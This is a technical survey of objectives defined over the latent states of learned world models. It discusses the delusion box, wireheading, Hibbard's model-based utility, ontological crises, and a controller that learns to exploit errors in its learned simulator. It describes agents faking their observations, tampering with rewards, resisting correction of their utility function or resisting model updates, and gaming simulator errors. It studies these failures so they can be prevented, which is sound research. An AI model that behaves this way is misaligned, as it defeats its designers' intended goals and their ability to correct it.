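# Objectives defined over the latent states of learned world models

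## Rewards, world models and latent states

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. In 1943, before such agents existed, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites an early machine version by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

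Today's world models are neural networks that learn from experience. Many of them compress each situation into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next vector from the current one and the chosen action. Designers often compute the agent's objective from the same vector. An objective is whatever the agent's planning or learning maximizes or minimizes, such as a reward, a utility, a cost or a distance to a goal. The agent's goal then concerns states that its own model has hypothesized. The question of what such a goal refers to first arose for idealized agents, and it is now a practical question for many agents that engineers have built.

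### The loop of observation, action and reward

Take a household robot with one job: to clear the breakfast cups off the kitchen table and put them in the dishwasher. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error, describes its situation as a loop. At each time step $t$ the robot receives an observation $o_t$ (a camera image) and picks an action $a_t$ (a movement of its arm). One step later it receives a new observation and a reward $r_{t+1}$, which is a single number. Say the owner has a button, and each press sends a 1. The robot learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected return as large as possible:

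$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The standard textbook account, Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, rests on the hypothesis that maximizing cumulative reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. The designer must therefore choose rewards that match the intended goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto count a robot's camera and motors as part of the environment, along with the computation of its reward, even if that computation happens inside the robot's body. They place the reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a stipulation of the formalism, and a real robot may still be able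 to tamper with the mechanism that computes its reward.

In the simplest version of the theory, the agent sees the state of the world, meaning everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A camera image doesn't contain all of that. A bare table looks the same whether the last cup is in the dishwasher or has rolled onto the floor. Images of the same kitchen also vary as the sun moves or the robot turns its head. When the environment has a true state $s_t$ and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it, the setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. To act well in it, the robot has to combine what it sees now with what it saw and did before.

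### How a world model turns images into latent states

Some authors use "latent state" for the environment's hidden state. Here, "true state" means that hidden state, such as where the cups are, and "latent state" means the vector in which the robot's world model summarizes the situation. They need separate names because the difficulty arises from how they differ.

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, breaks a typical world model into four learned functions:

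$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
\text{latent dynamics:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The memory $h_t$ holds information from earlier images and actions. The encoder combines it with the new image to produce $z_t$, and the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ makes up the latent state. If a cup slides behind the cereal box, the image no longer shows it, but the memory can still hold information about it. The latent dynamics predict $z_t$ before the image arrives, and training brings the prediction and the encoder's output closer together. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from the latent state. According to Oh, this reconstruction grounds the model in what the sensors register, though some designs omit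 it.

This training doesn't give the individual coordinates of $z_t$ fixed meanings. Swapping the third and seventh coordinates, and making the same swap wherever another network reads them, leaves every prediction unchanged. No coordinate has to represent "cup on table", and one that does after a month of training may no longer do so after two.

Once trained, the model can predict future latent states without new camera images. It encodes the current image, then repeatedly takes an action from a policy or a candidate plan, updates the memory, and samples the next latent state, for as many steps as the designer wants. The resulting sequence of latent states is called an imagined rollout. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so small errors can build up.

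### Planning with the model, and training inside it

Imagined rollouts have two main uses. One is planning at decision time. The robot considers many possible sequences of arm movements, uses the model to predict where each leads, and scores the predicted outcomes. It often searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples, for example, five hundred sequences at random, keeps the best fifty, fits a new sampling distribution to those, and samples again. After a few rounds, the samples cluster around one plan. The robot then carries out only the first movement, takes a new image and plans again, so that real observations keep correcting the model's predictions.

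The other use is to train an actor, the network that chooses actions, on imagined rollouts, while a critic, a second network, estimates how much reward will follow from each latent state. At breakfast time the robot then reacts without any search. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the trade-off between this approach and planning at decision time. Training in imagination does the computation in advance. Planning at decision time adapts at once when the goal changes, for instance when the owner wants the glasses cleared too, but the model's errors carry over into every new plan.

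*LaLa-World* (2026) briefly surveys well-known systems that predict rewards and others that don't. Among those that do, PlaNet plans with CEM, Dreamer trains an actor and critic on imagined rollouts, and MuZero runs a tree search over latent states. A more recent group of models predicts future states but not rewards, and their planners search for actions that lead toward a goal image.

Both uses need a way to score imagined rollouts, which contain only a sequence of latent states, with no camera images and no owner at the button. The score may come from a reward head, a small network that has learned to predict button presses from latent states. It may instead be the distance to a goal embedding, the vector that the encoder produces from a photograph of a cleared table. A designer could decode each imagined state into an image and score that, but this takes extra computation and brings back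 the weaknesses of scoring images. Objectives over latent states are common because those states are already available in an imagined rollout.

### Four things an objective can read

The owner's button is the simplest input. Arbital's *Environmental goals* has an example similar to the kitchen one, in which a human observer presses a button on seeing an apricot on a plate. This works as long as presses and apricots coincide. But the robot's learning maximizes presses, so a kitchen robot that presses the button itself gets the reward while the cups are still on the table. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that a reward, however abstract, has to come from some physical sensor or set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with it. The usual name for this is wireheading.

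Suppose instead that the robot scores its own observations, with one point for every image of the kitchen that contains no cups. The essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* treats such designs as an answer to the easy version of wireheading. The scoring function is now part of the planning loop, so the robot uses its current function to rate a plan to seize the button, and the plan gets no points. But the robot can still manipulate the images. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can simply close its eyes. They add that some function of the full history of actions and observations would always give the right reward, but that it is often too complicated to use in practice.

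The owner cares about the true state, meaning where the cups actually are. No sensor provides that state, so no objective can be computed directly from it. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a research agenda, lists among its open problems how to make a system pursue goals about the environment rather than about its own sensory data.

The remaining option is to define reward over the latent state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this belief-based reward and credit it to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. The reward function takes the agent's summary of the situation as input, and observations matter only because they keep that summary accurate. When the robot closes its eyes, its model still has to predict what the camera will show when they open again, so it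 will tend to keep representing the cups as on the table. An objective defined over the latent state can then avoid rewarding the robot for closing its eyes.

Everitt and colleagues state two conditions for the argument. First, the latent state must contain the relevant fact. If a cup falls behind the stove, where no later image could reveal it, a model can learn to predict images without keeping track of the cup. Second, the reward function must interpret the latent state correctly, or the agent may reach states that the function wrongly rewards as successes. For learned models, the second condition is harder to meet because their coordinates have no labels.

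### What holds the objective to the world

An anchor is whatever outside the latent space ties an objective to the world. For the kitchen robot, it could be the owner's button presses, a person's labels on recorded images, or the photograph of the cleared table. Reconstruction of observations is a partial anchor, because it keeps latent states informative about the kitchen but does not determine which states of the kitchen are good. An anchor may also apply only part of the time. Button presses train the reward head on situations the robot has been in, but they are absent when a planner uses the same reward head to evaluate situations the robot has never been in.

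Three things can go wrong with such an arrangement.

Representation drift is change in how an encoder maps situations to latent states as it continues to learn. If the objective stays fixed, the same situation can receive different scores at different times. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model encodes 90 percent confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1) and another encodes it as (0.1, 0.9), so switching between the models makes a fixed reward function encourage the opposite behaviour.

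Model exploitation means choosing actions because the model or the objective wrongly scores them high. A model whose training data contains no tall stacks may predict that the robot can carry ten cups at once, and a planner that compares hundreds of plans is likely to come across one that relies on this error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines exploitation as a case where a policy $\pi$ has a higher expected return than another policy $\pi'$ under the model but a lower one in reality.

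A goal specification has no anchor when nothing outside the latent space determines which situations the objective favours. Suppose the robot's objective is to reach latent states far from any it has met before. Whether spilled flour counts as farther away than a cleared table then depends on how the encoder happens to arrange kitchens in the latent space, and no fact about cups makes either answer correct.

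Some researchers call any use of a model "exploitation", good or bad. Others reserve the word for errors in predicted transitions, as *RENEW* (2026) does, and speak of reward hacking when the fault lies in the reward function. The broad definition suits latent-state agents better, because the dynamics and the reward head are both learned networks that work on the same vector, and an error in either can give an imagined rollout too high a score. The three failures need different remedies. Freezing the encoder stops drift, and more experience with stacked cups should reduce that exploit. Neither supplies a missing anchor, because the robot cannot learn from any amount of kitchen data that the owner wants the table clear.

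### Ten cases

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent compute utility on a model it learns, which raises the anchor problem in its simplest form because the designer has to write a utility function over a model that does not exist yet. *World Models* (David Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trains an agent inside its own learned simulator, which tests whether the agent exploits that simulator. Dreamer learns its reward predictor together with the latent state, which raises the question of how far a received reward can keep an objective fixed during imagined rollouts. Training a Dreamer agent on a chain of tasks tests drift directly. MuZero drops reconstruction and trains its latent state only to predict reward, value and policy, so it bears on how much of the world such a state still has to represent.

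Two cases concern objectives computed from the model itself. Plan2Explore rewards disagreement between latent predictions, and another study compares three such drives in one Dreamer agent: novelty, information gain and empowerment (roughly, the agent's influence over what happens next). Both help to answer what an objective means when it isn't tied to a task. The cost module proposed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun raises that question along with the problem of drift, because its built-in drives never change while the representation they are computed from does. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 define the objective with a goal image, which raises the question of whether one encoded image specifies enough of what the user wants. LeWorldModel, the most recent of the ten, raises the question of what a planner does when a state that is close to the goal in latent space is not close to it in the world.

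## Hibbard's proposal: utility computed on a learned model of the environment

Hibbard was answering a thought experiment from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They asked what various ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent fake its own observations.

### The delusion box

Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. It keeps the programs that reproduce its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful in an argument about incentives because nobody can blame an ideal agent's bad behaviour on poor planning.

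The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. It applies a function $d$ to each observation the world produces and passes the result to the agent. The agent chooses $d$ as part of each action, and until it does, the box leaves observations unchanged. For the kitchen robot, the box would be a screen strapped over its camera, on which the robot could play any video.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents. The reward-seeking agent reads its reward from a slot in the observation, so it programs the box to write 1, the maximum, into that slot at every step. It can prefer to use the box without being sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be its probability that there is a box and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box has an expected reward of at least $p$ per step, and abstaining has one of at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, so the agent uses the box whenever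 $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r = 0.5$, this bound is two-thirds.

The goal-seeking agent scores a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that score. Suppose the shortest run of observations that would show this takes three steps, while actually reaching the goal takes ten. The agent then prefers the box once the box's probability exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than one percent. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something monotonous because it might predict the real world incorrectly.

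The knowledge-seeking agent scores highest when its observations rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Watching the output of its own program rules out very little, so it has no reason to keep the box running. Ring and Orseau support these claims with arguments, not full proofs. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows which environment it is in.

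The agents also differ in how much information they lose by using the box. The reward-seeking agent can fake the reward and leave its observations unchanged, so it stays well informed. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment.

### Two steps from history to utility

Curiosity is a narrow purpose, and Hibbard wanted to prevent self-delusion in agents with goals that people would choose. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011; published in a journal in 2012) uses his own dogs as an example. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief. A film on television deludes his senses, but it changes only his model of a make-believe world.

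The formal version has two steps. Let $h = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$ be the history of actions and observations. The agent first infers a model $q$ from it:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} \; P(h \mid q')\, 2^{-|q'|}$$

Here $P(h \mid q')$ is the probability that model $q'$ produces the observations in $h$, given the actions, and $|q'|$ is the length of the model written as a program. The formula balances how well a model fits the observations against how simple it is. In Hibbard's illustration, a model that always outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. AIXI uses a weighted mixture of programs, whereas Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable one. No known algorithm finds that program in general, so a working agent would have to use a good approximation.

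The model has internal states that the agent never observes, and one history $h$ may be compatible with many sequences $z$ of such states. In the second step the agent averages over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} u_q(h, z)\, P(z \mid h, q)$$

The term $u_q(h,z)$ is the utility of the history $h$ if the internal states were $z$. The agent then plans as usual, choosing actions that maximize the expected discounted sum of $u(h)$ over the futures its model predicts. If the kitchen robot's model gives a 70 percent chance that the last cup is in the dishwasher and a 30 percent chance that it is on the floor, and these outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0, then $u(h) = 0.7$. The robot should not be able to raise that number by playing a video of a tidy kitchen over its own camera, because the history includes the action that started the video. This is why Hibbard insists that utility depend on actions as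 well as observations.

Formally, $u(h)$ is still a function of the history. Everitt and colleagues point out that a summary cannot contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a designer could in principle express any such goal over the history directly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalize AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories and count Hibbard's among those they cover. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, so the designer faces a choice that Hibbard did not, which is whether to assign a utility to the truncated history, as if the agent had died, or treat what follows as unknown. Hibbard's approach makes the goal more convenient to specify, because a designer can state it over a few variables in a model, such as where each cup is, without scoring every possible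 stream of camera images.

### A box that the agent leaves switched off

Hibbard supports the proposal with two small worlds. The simpler one contains a single bit $s$ and a hidden two-bit clock, $r$ and $v$. Every fourth step, when both clock bits are zero, $s$ takes a new random value, and in between it stays the same. The agent sets three bits of its own. Bit $a$ is a bet on the next value of $s$, bit $b$ switches the delusion box on, and bit $c$ is what the box displays. The agent sees one bit:

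$$o_t = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } b_t \text{ is true} \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its utility is 1 whenever the bet matches $s$, and 0 otherwise.

During a training phase the agent only learns. It can discover that $s$ is distinct from $o$ by switching the box on for a step or two and then off. The observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than $o$ must have stored that value, and a model without such a variable fits the history badly.

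With the box off, the agent bets correctly on three steps out of four and guesses at random on the fourth, which gives an average utility of $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. With the box always on, it loses track of $s$ and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If utility instead compares the bet with $o$, the agent can switch the box on, display its own bet and score 1 at every step. It then prefers the box on, even though the world and the box are the same.

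The calculation does not rule out all use of the box, however. Since $s$ keeps its value for four steps, the agent needs only one accurate observation after each change and can use the box on the other three steps without losing utility. Hibbard acknowledges a similar limit for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Such an agent has a reason to protect the information that its utility depends on, but no general reason to avoid illusions. Hibbard also says that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents.

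### Whether the agent would rewrite its utility function

An agent that declines the delusion box might still reprogram itself to be satisfied with fakes. To study this, Hibbard lets each action include the choice of a successor. A policy $\pi$ maps a history to a pair $(a, \pi')$, where $a$ is the next action and $\pi'$ is the policy that takes over afterwards. Its value is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha),$$

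where the last term averages over the next observation. The same function $u$, the agent's current one, scores every future step. A successor that enjoys faked images of a tidy kitchen therefore gets no credit for that enjoyment.

Hibbard proves that the policy $\pi^*$, which always picks the pair with the highest value, never picks a successor other than itself. Suppose that after some history, switching to a different policy had a higher value. Then, for at least one possible next observation, the other policy would achieve a higher value than $\pi^*$. The utility at that moment is the same for both, so the other policy must pick a pair with a higher value next. This contradicts the definition of $\pi^*$. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

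Hibbard's result depends heavily on that last assumption. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that Hibbard establishes only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. An agent that ignores how self-modification will affect its later actions also has such a policy, but it is indifferent between that policy and others that modify it disastrously. They prove a stronger result for agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their current utility function: every optimal policy then makes only harmless changes, at least along the histories that the agent actually encounters. Such an agent may still fake the input to its utility function, as in the delusion box, and it will resist a designer who wants to correct a utility function that was wrong from the start.

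Neither proof covers changes to the model. In Hibbard's framework, the agent improves its model by reviewing its history, and this does not count as self-modification. The utility function's definition can therefore stay the same while the model it refers to changes.

### A goal for a model that does not exist yet

The main drawback, which Hibbard acknowledges, is that the agent needs its utility function from the first step, before it has learned the model on which to compute it. The designer can program both the model and the utility function in advance for chess, but no model-based utility function is possible in a wholly unknown environment. For the physical world, which lies between these cases, Hibbard has the designer write a specification that an algorithm later matches to structures in the learned model. The specification could be text, images, recordings or tables of numbers. One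 of his examples is a utility of 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. If the specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps exploring to look for a match. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and does not give their details.

Hibbard's other example shows how a specification can match a variable in a learned model. The agent sees two bits, and the designer wants it to bet on a third, so the specification picks out the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe. With the delusion box off, the observed pair runs through a repeating sequence of seven values, apart from a one percent chance of a disturbance at each step. Two bits can distinguish only four states, so any model that explains the sequence needs a third bit. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidate combinations of rules and starting values, and only the intended rules, in two equivalent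 forms, reproduced the sequence. The learned model therefore contains exactly one unobserved variable, which is the one the specification picks out.

The kitchen robot's latent state has unlabelled coordinates and no such convenient structure. *Ontology identification* considers a goal that looks much more precise, making as much diamond as possible, and gives the agent unlimited computing power. It still predicts that writing the utility function by hand would be difficult. Dreamer replaces the written specification with a reward head trained on received rewards, but this doesn't settle whether it avoids the delusion box.

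### Selected for prediction

Even a perfect matching algorithm can only find variables that the model contains, and the agent selects its model for fit and brevity. If Hibbard's second world had a fourth bit $w$ that never influenced anything the agent sees, models with and without $w$ would predict equally well. The model without $w$ is shorter, so the inference step would discard $w$. If the designer cared about $w$, the goal would then have nothing correct to refer to. It may refer to the wrong variable without any warning, because "the variable that neither observation shows" would still match exactly one variable in the learned model.

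Alex Mennen's essay *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* takes a related approach, defining utility directly on pairs of a program and a sequence of actions. The agent averages over all programs that fit its observations, so it never has to commit to one model, and the utility function already covers every model it might come to believe. Mennen says the remaining task is to compute everything that happens in a given program and decide how desirable it is. Deciding this requires solving Hibbard's matching problem for every possible program.

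The average also includes only programs that the agent can consider, and Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains why the real world may not be among them. Suppose the agent considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps between observations. Running them all takes the agent more than $t$ steps, so the world that contains the agent must also compute for more than $t$ steps and is not one of its hypotheses. The agent therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero. Every model it can use is then an approximation, and it keeps the ones that predict its inputs well, but these may not preserve the facts that utility depends on. One could restrict the proposal to utility functions that change little when the model is slightly wrong. But the agent measures how wrong a model is by the model's predictions, so someone would still have to show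 that models with similar predictions also agree about utility.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, grants that the proposal needs an accurate model but argues that an inaccurate one leads to simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but it doesn't address the omission of $w$. Mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer produces wrong predictions, so a test shot at the wall would correct the mistake. But a model can lack the bit $w$ and still predict every observation as well as possible, so no experiment would correct the omission.

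Everitt and colleagues offer a more useful reply in their 2019 paper on reward tampering. A model may omit a cup behind the stove because no later image could reveal it, but for many tasks a revealing observation is possible. The reward function can require clear evidence of success, which gives the agent a reason to seek such observations. If a robot is rewarded only once its model is confident that every cup is in the dishwasher, it has a reason to open the door and look, and tracking cups helps the model predict what the robot will see. This does not help with goals about events the agent can never observe. Such goals were part of the appeal of defining utility over more than observations.

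### When a better model replaces the old one

Suppose the specification has been matched to the agent's model, so the goal is in place, and the agent then learns a better model with different variables. Hibbard expects this to happen and allows that the match may then change, but gives no rule for changing it.

According to a 2019 analysis by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that foresees how a new model would change its later behaviour may have an incentive to keep the old model, and so to resist learning. An agent that plans as if it will always use its present model to choose actions lacks that incentive, but its aims can shift with each update. A third option is to change the utility function along with the model, so that the goal stays the same.

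De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tries to work out how to do that. "Ontology" here means the set of states and objects in a model. In de Blanc's opening example, an agent taught classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its utility function is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

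De Blanc's procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model's matrices are written $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new model's $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. De Blanc seeks a map $\phi$ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function is $U \circ \phi$, where $U$ is the old one. It gives each new state the expected utility of the old states under that distribution.

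To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a second map in the opposite direction, here called $\psi$, such that each model can stand in for the other:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi &\approx T_1^x, & \phi\, T_1^x\, \psi &\approx T_0^x, \\
A_0\, \phi &\approx A_1, & A_1\, \psi &\approx A_0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition requires that translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there and translating back give about the same result as taking the action in the new model. The conditions on $A$ require the two models to predict similar sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps, without using the names of the states, to make the mismatch small. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another.

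De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can step left or right, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

In the best of ten search runs, the two ends of the new corridor map to the two ends of the old one. Counting from the left, the second new cell maps to the second old cell, and the fourth new cell to the third old cell. The new middle cell maps to the second old cell with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The old utilities were $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the new ones are $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, and the agent still heads for the right end.

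De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. The search settled on several different solutions depending on where it started, and it would be far too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same, and it has no version for continuous states, which neural world models use. An encoder that keeps training changes its model slightly with every update without computing a $\phi$. Experiments with a Dreamer agent on a chain of tasks test this situation directly.

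A different goal in the same corridor shows a problem that a better search would not fix. The right end is easy to carry over to the new model, because the agent can see it and because stepping right from there leaves the agent in place. Suppose instead that the old goal was the third cell, with utilities $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. The same map then gives $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$, and the agent walks to the fourth cell. That is correct if the designer meant the cell next to the right end. If the designer meant a charging point two steps from the left end, the agent now walks past it. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so the old utility function does not record which one the designer meant.

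## World Models (2018): an agent that exploits errors in its learned simulator

Hibbard's agent adopts the most probable model and plans as if it were correct. But a learned model of a complicated environment is bound to be wrong somewhere, and an agent trained inside it can learn to depend on the errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the first clear example of this with deep neural networks. The paper revives Schmidhuber's 1990 design. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2018 paper was the first to make training in latent space work at scale from images.

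### Vision, memory and controller

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has three parts, which they train one after another. The vision part is an encoder and decoder for single images, with latent vector $z_t$. The memory keeps a hidden state $h_t$ and predicts the next latent vector from $z_t$, $h_t$ and the action $a_t$. Its output is a mixture of five Gaussian distributions, so it can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. The controller is a single linear layer:

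$$a_t = W\,[z_t \; h_t] + b$$

In the main experiment, the vision part has about 4.4 million parameters, the memory 1.7 million and the controller 1,088. The controller is small enough to train with an evolutionary method that requires only final scores. Each generation contains 64 slightly different controllers that play 16 games each, and the next generation moves toward those with the highest average scores.

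Ha and Schmidhuber first tried a car-racing game. The world model learned from images alone, and the controller trained in the real game with the real reward. This controller averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. A controller that could read $z_t$ but not $h_t$ averaged 632, so the hidden state carries useful information about what comes next.

### A game that takes place in the model

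In the second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in an imagined game instead of the real one. In *Take Cover*, a scenario in the research platform VizDoom, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player dodges left and right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the vision part and the memory on them. They also trained the memory to predict whether the player dies in the next frame. The imagined game ends when the predicted probability of death is above 50 percent.

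The controller is trained to maximize the number of steps before the model predicts death. The model learns to predict death from recorded games, but its training ends before the controller's begins. If the model wrongly predicts that the player survives a fireball, no data from the real game corrects the error while the controller is learning.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that, in some games, kept the imagined monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving in certain ways, which is impossible in the real game.

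Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the memory's errors. The memory had learned from random play, so unusual movements could lead to situations where its predictions were poor. The controller could also read the memory's hidden state, $h_t$, and they compare this to seeing inside the game engine. In the imagined game, $h_t$ helps determine what the monsters do next, so a controller that reads $h_t$ and influences it through its actions can influence the monsters. In the real game, $h_t$ only summarizes what has happened, and the monsters act independently of it. This explanation is plausible, but Ha and Schmidhuber report no *Take Cover* run without the hidden state, so it is unclear how much that access contributed.

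The fireball trick relies on errors in the model, not on faked observations, so Hibbard's defence against the delusion box doesn't help here.

### What randomness changes

The memory has a temperature setting, $\tau$, that controls how randomly it samples the next latent vector. At a low temperature it nearly always samples from the most likely of the five distributions, and it uses the others more often as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The number after each ± is the spread between games.

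| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | none | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Almost any controller therefore gets a nearly perfect score in the simulator, so it learns nothing from training and does about as well as random play in the real game. This fault differs from the fireball trick because a controller has to discover the trick.

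More randomness helps with both problems. The monsters start firing again, so the controller has something to learn. Each step also adds noise, so a trick that requires bringing the hidden state to a particular value becomes unreliable and earns a poor average over 16 games. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game is harder than the real one: fireballs move erratically, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Controllers trained there do better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the imagined game is so hard that controllers learn less, although their scores in the real game vary less.

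Scores in the model would have been a bad guide to choosing the temperature, because they are highest at 0.10, where the real score is lowest. Identifying 1.15 as the best setting required tests in the real game, so the real game was still part of what tied the agent's training to real performance.

A reviewer of the paper's NeurIPS version asked whether adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic model would have worked as well. The table doesn't test this, because every controller in it trained with the mixture. Ha and Schmidhuber defend the mixture on the grounds that it can jump between discrete events. Adding a little noise to a prediction of no fireball would probably not produce a fireball.

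### Why a search favours overrated plans

The same problem can arise whenever an optimizer chooses by a model's scores. Suppose a planner compares $n$ plans. Plan $i$ has true value $v_i$, and the model scores it $v_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The model is as likely to underrate any given plan as to overrate it, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a large positive error makes a plan more likely to be picked.

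The error of the chosen plan is at most the largest of the $n$ errors. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \varepsilon_i}\big] \;=\; n\, e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2 \ln n}/s$ gives

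$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] \;\le\; s\sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

With 300 plans, the expected overrating is at most about $3.4s$, and it is about $2.9s$ if all the plans are equally good. The bound is $1.8s$ for five plans and $3.7s$ for a thousand, so searching more plans increases the overrating, but slowly.

A planner can overrate its chosen plan and still choose well. If the errors are equally large for all plans, a wider search tends to find better plans, though not as good as their scores. But if the errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, a wider search can make the real outcome worse. Suppose the kitchen robot's ordinary plans are each worth 10, with errors of standard deviation 1, while plans to carry ten cups at once are each worth only 5, with errors of standard deviation 3. With five plans of each kind, the best ordinary plan scores about 11.2 on average and the best ten-cup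 plan about 8.5. With 300 of each kind, the averages are 12.9 and 13.6, and the planner picks a ten-cup plan, worth 5 rather than 10, more often than not.

The bound assumes that the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and that the planner picks candidate plans independently of them. Similar plans tend to share errors, which reduces the overrating, and an error common to every plan doesn't affect the choice. Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian increase the overrating. The cross-entropy method violates the independence assumption because each round samples around the previous winners, some of which won because the model overrated them. Evolution does so in a similar way. Averaging over 16 games reduces the effect of luck, but all 16 share the model's mistakes. The argument also applies to planners that minimize distance to a goal embedding, such as LeWorldModel's.

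### Short plans, few candidates and early stopping

The size of the effect in current agents depends on their design. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that takes five candidate plans from a policy network and improves each with one step of gradient ascent on the predicted return. PlaNet samples 1,000 candidates in each of ten rounds. Spieler and Behnke added their planner to Dreamer and tested it on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the plans are short enough for errors to stay small, and that replanning at every step corrects some of the remaining errors.

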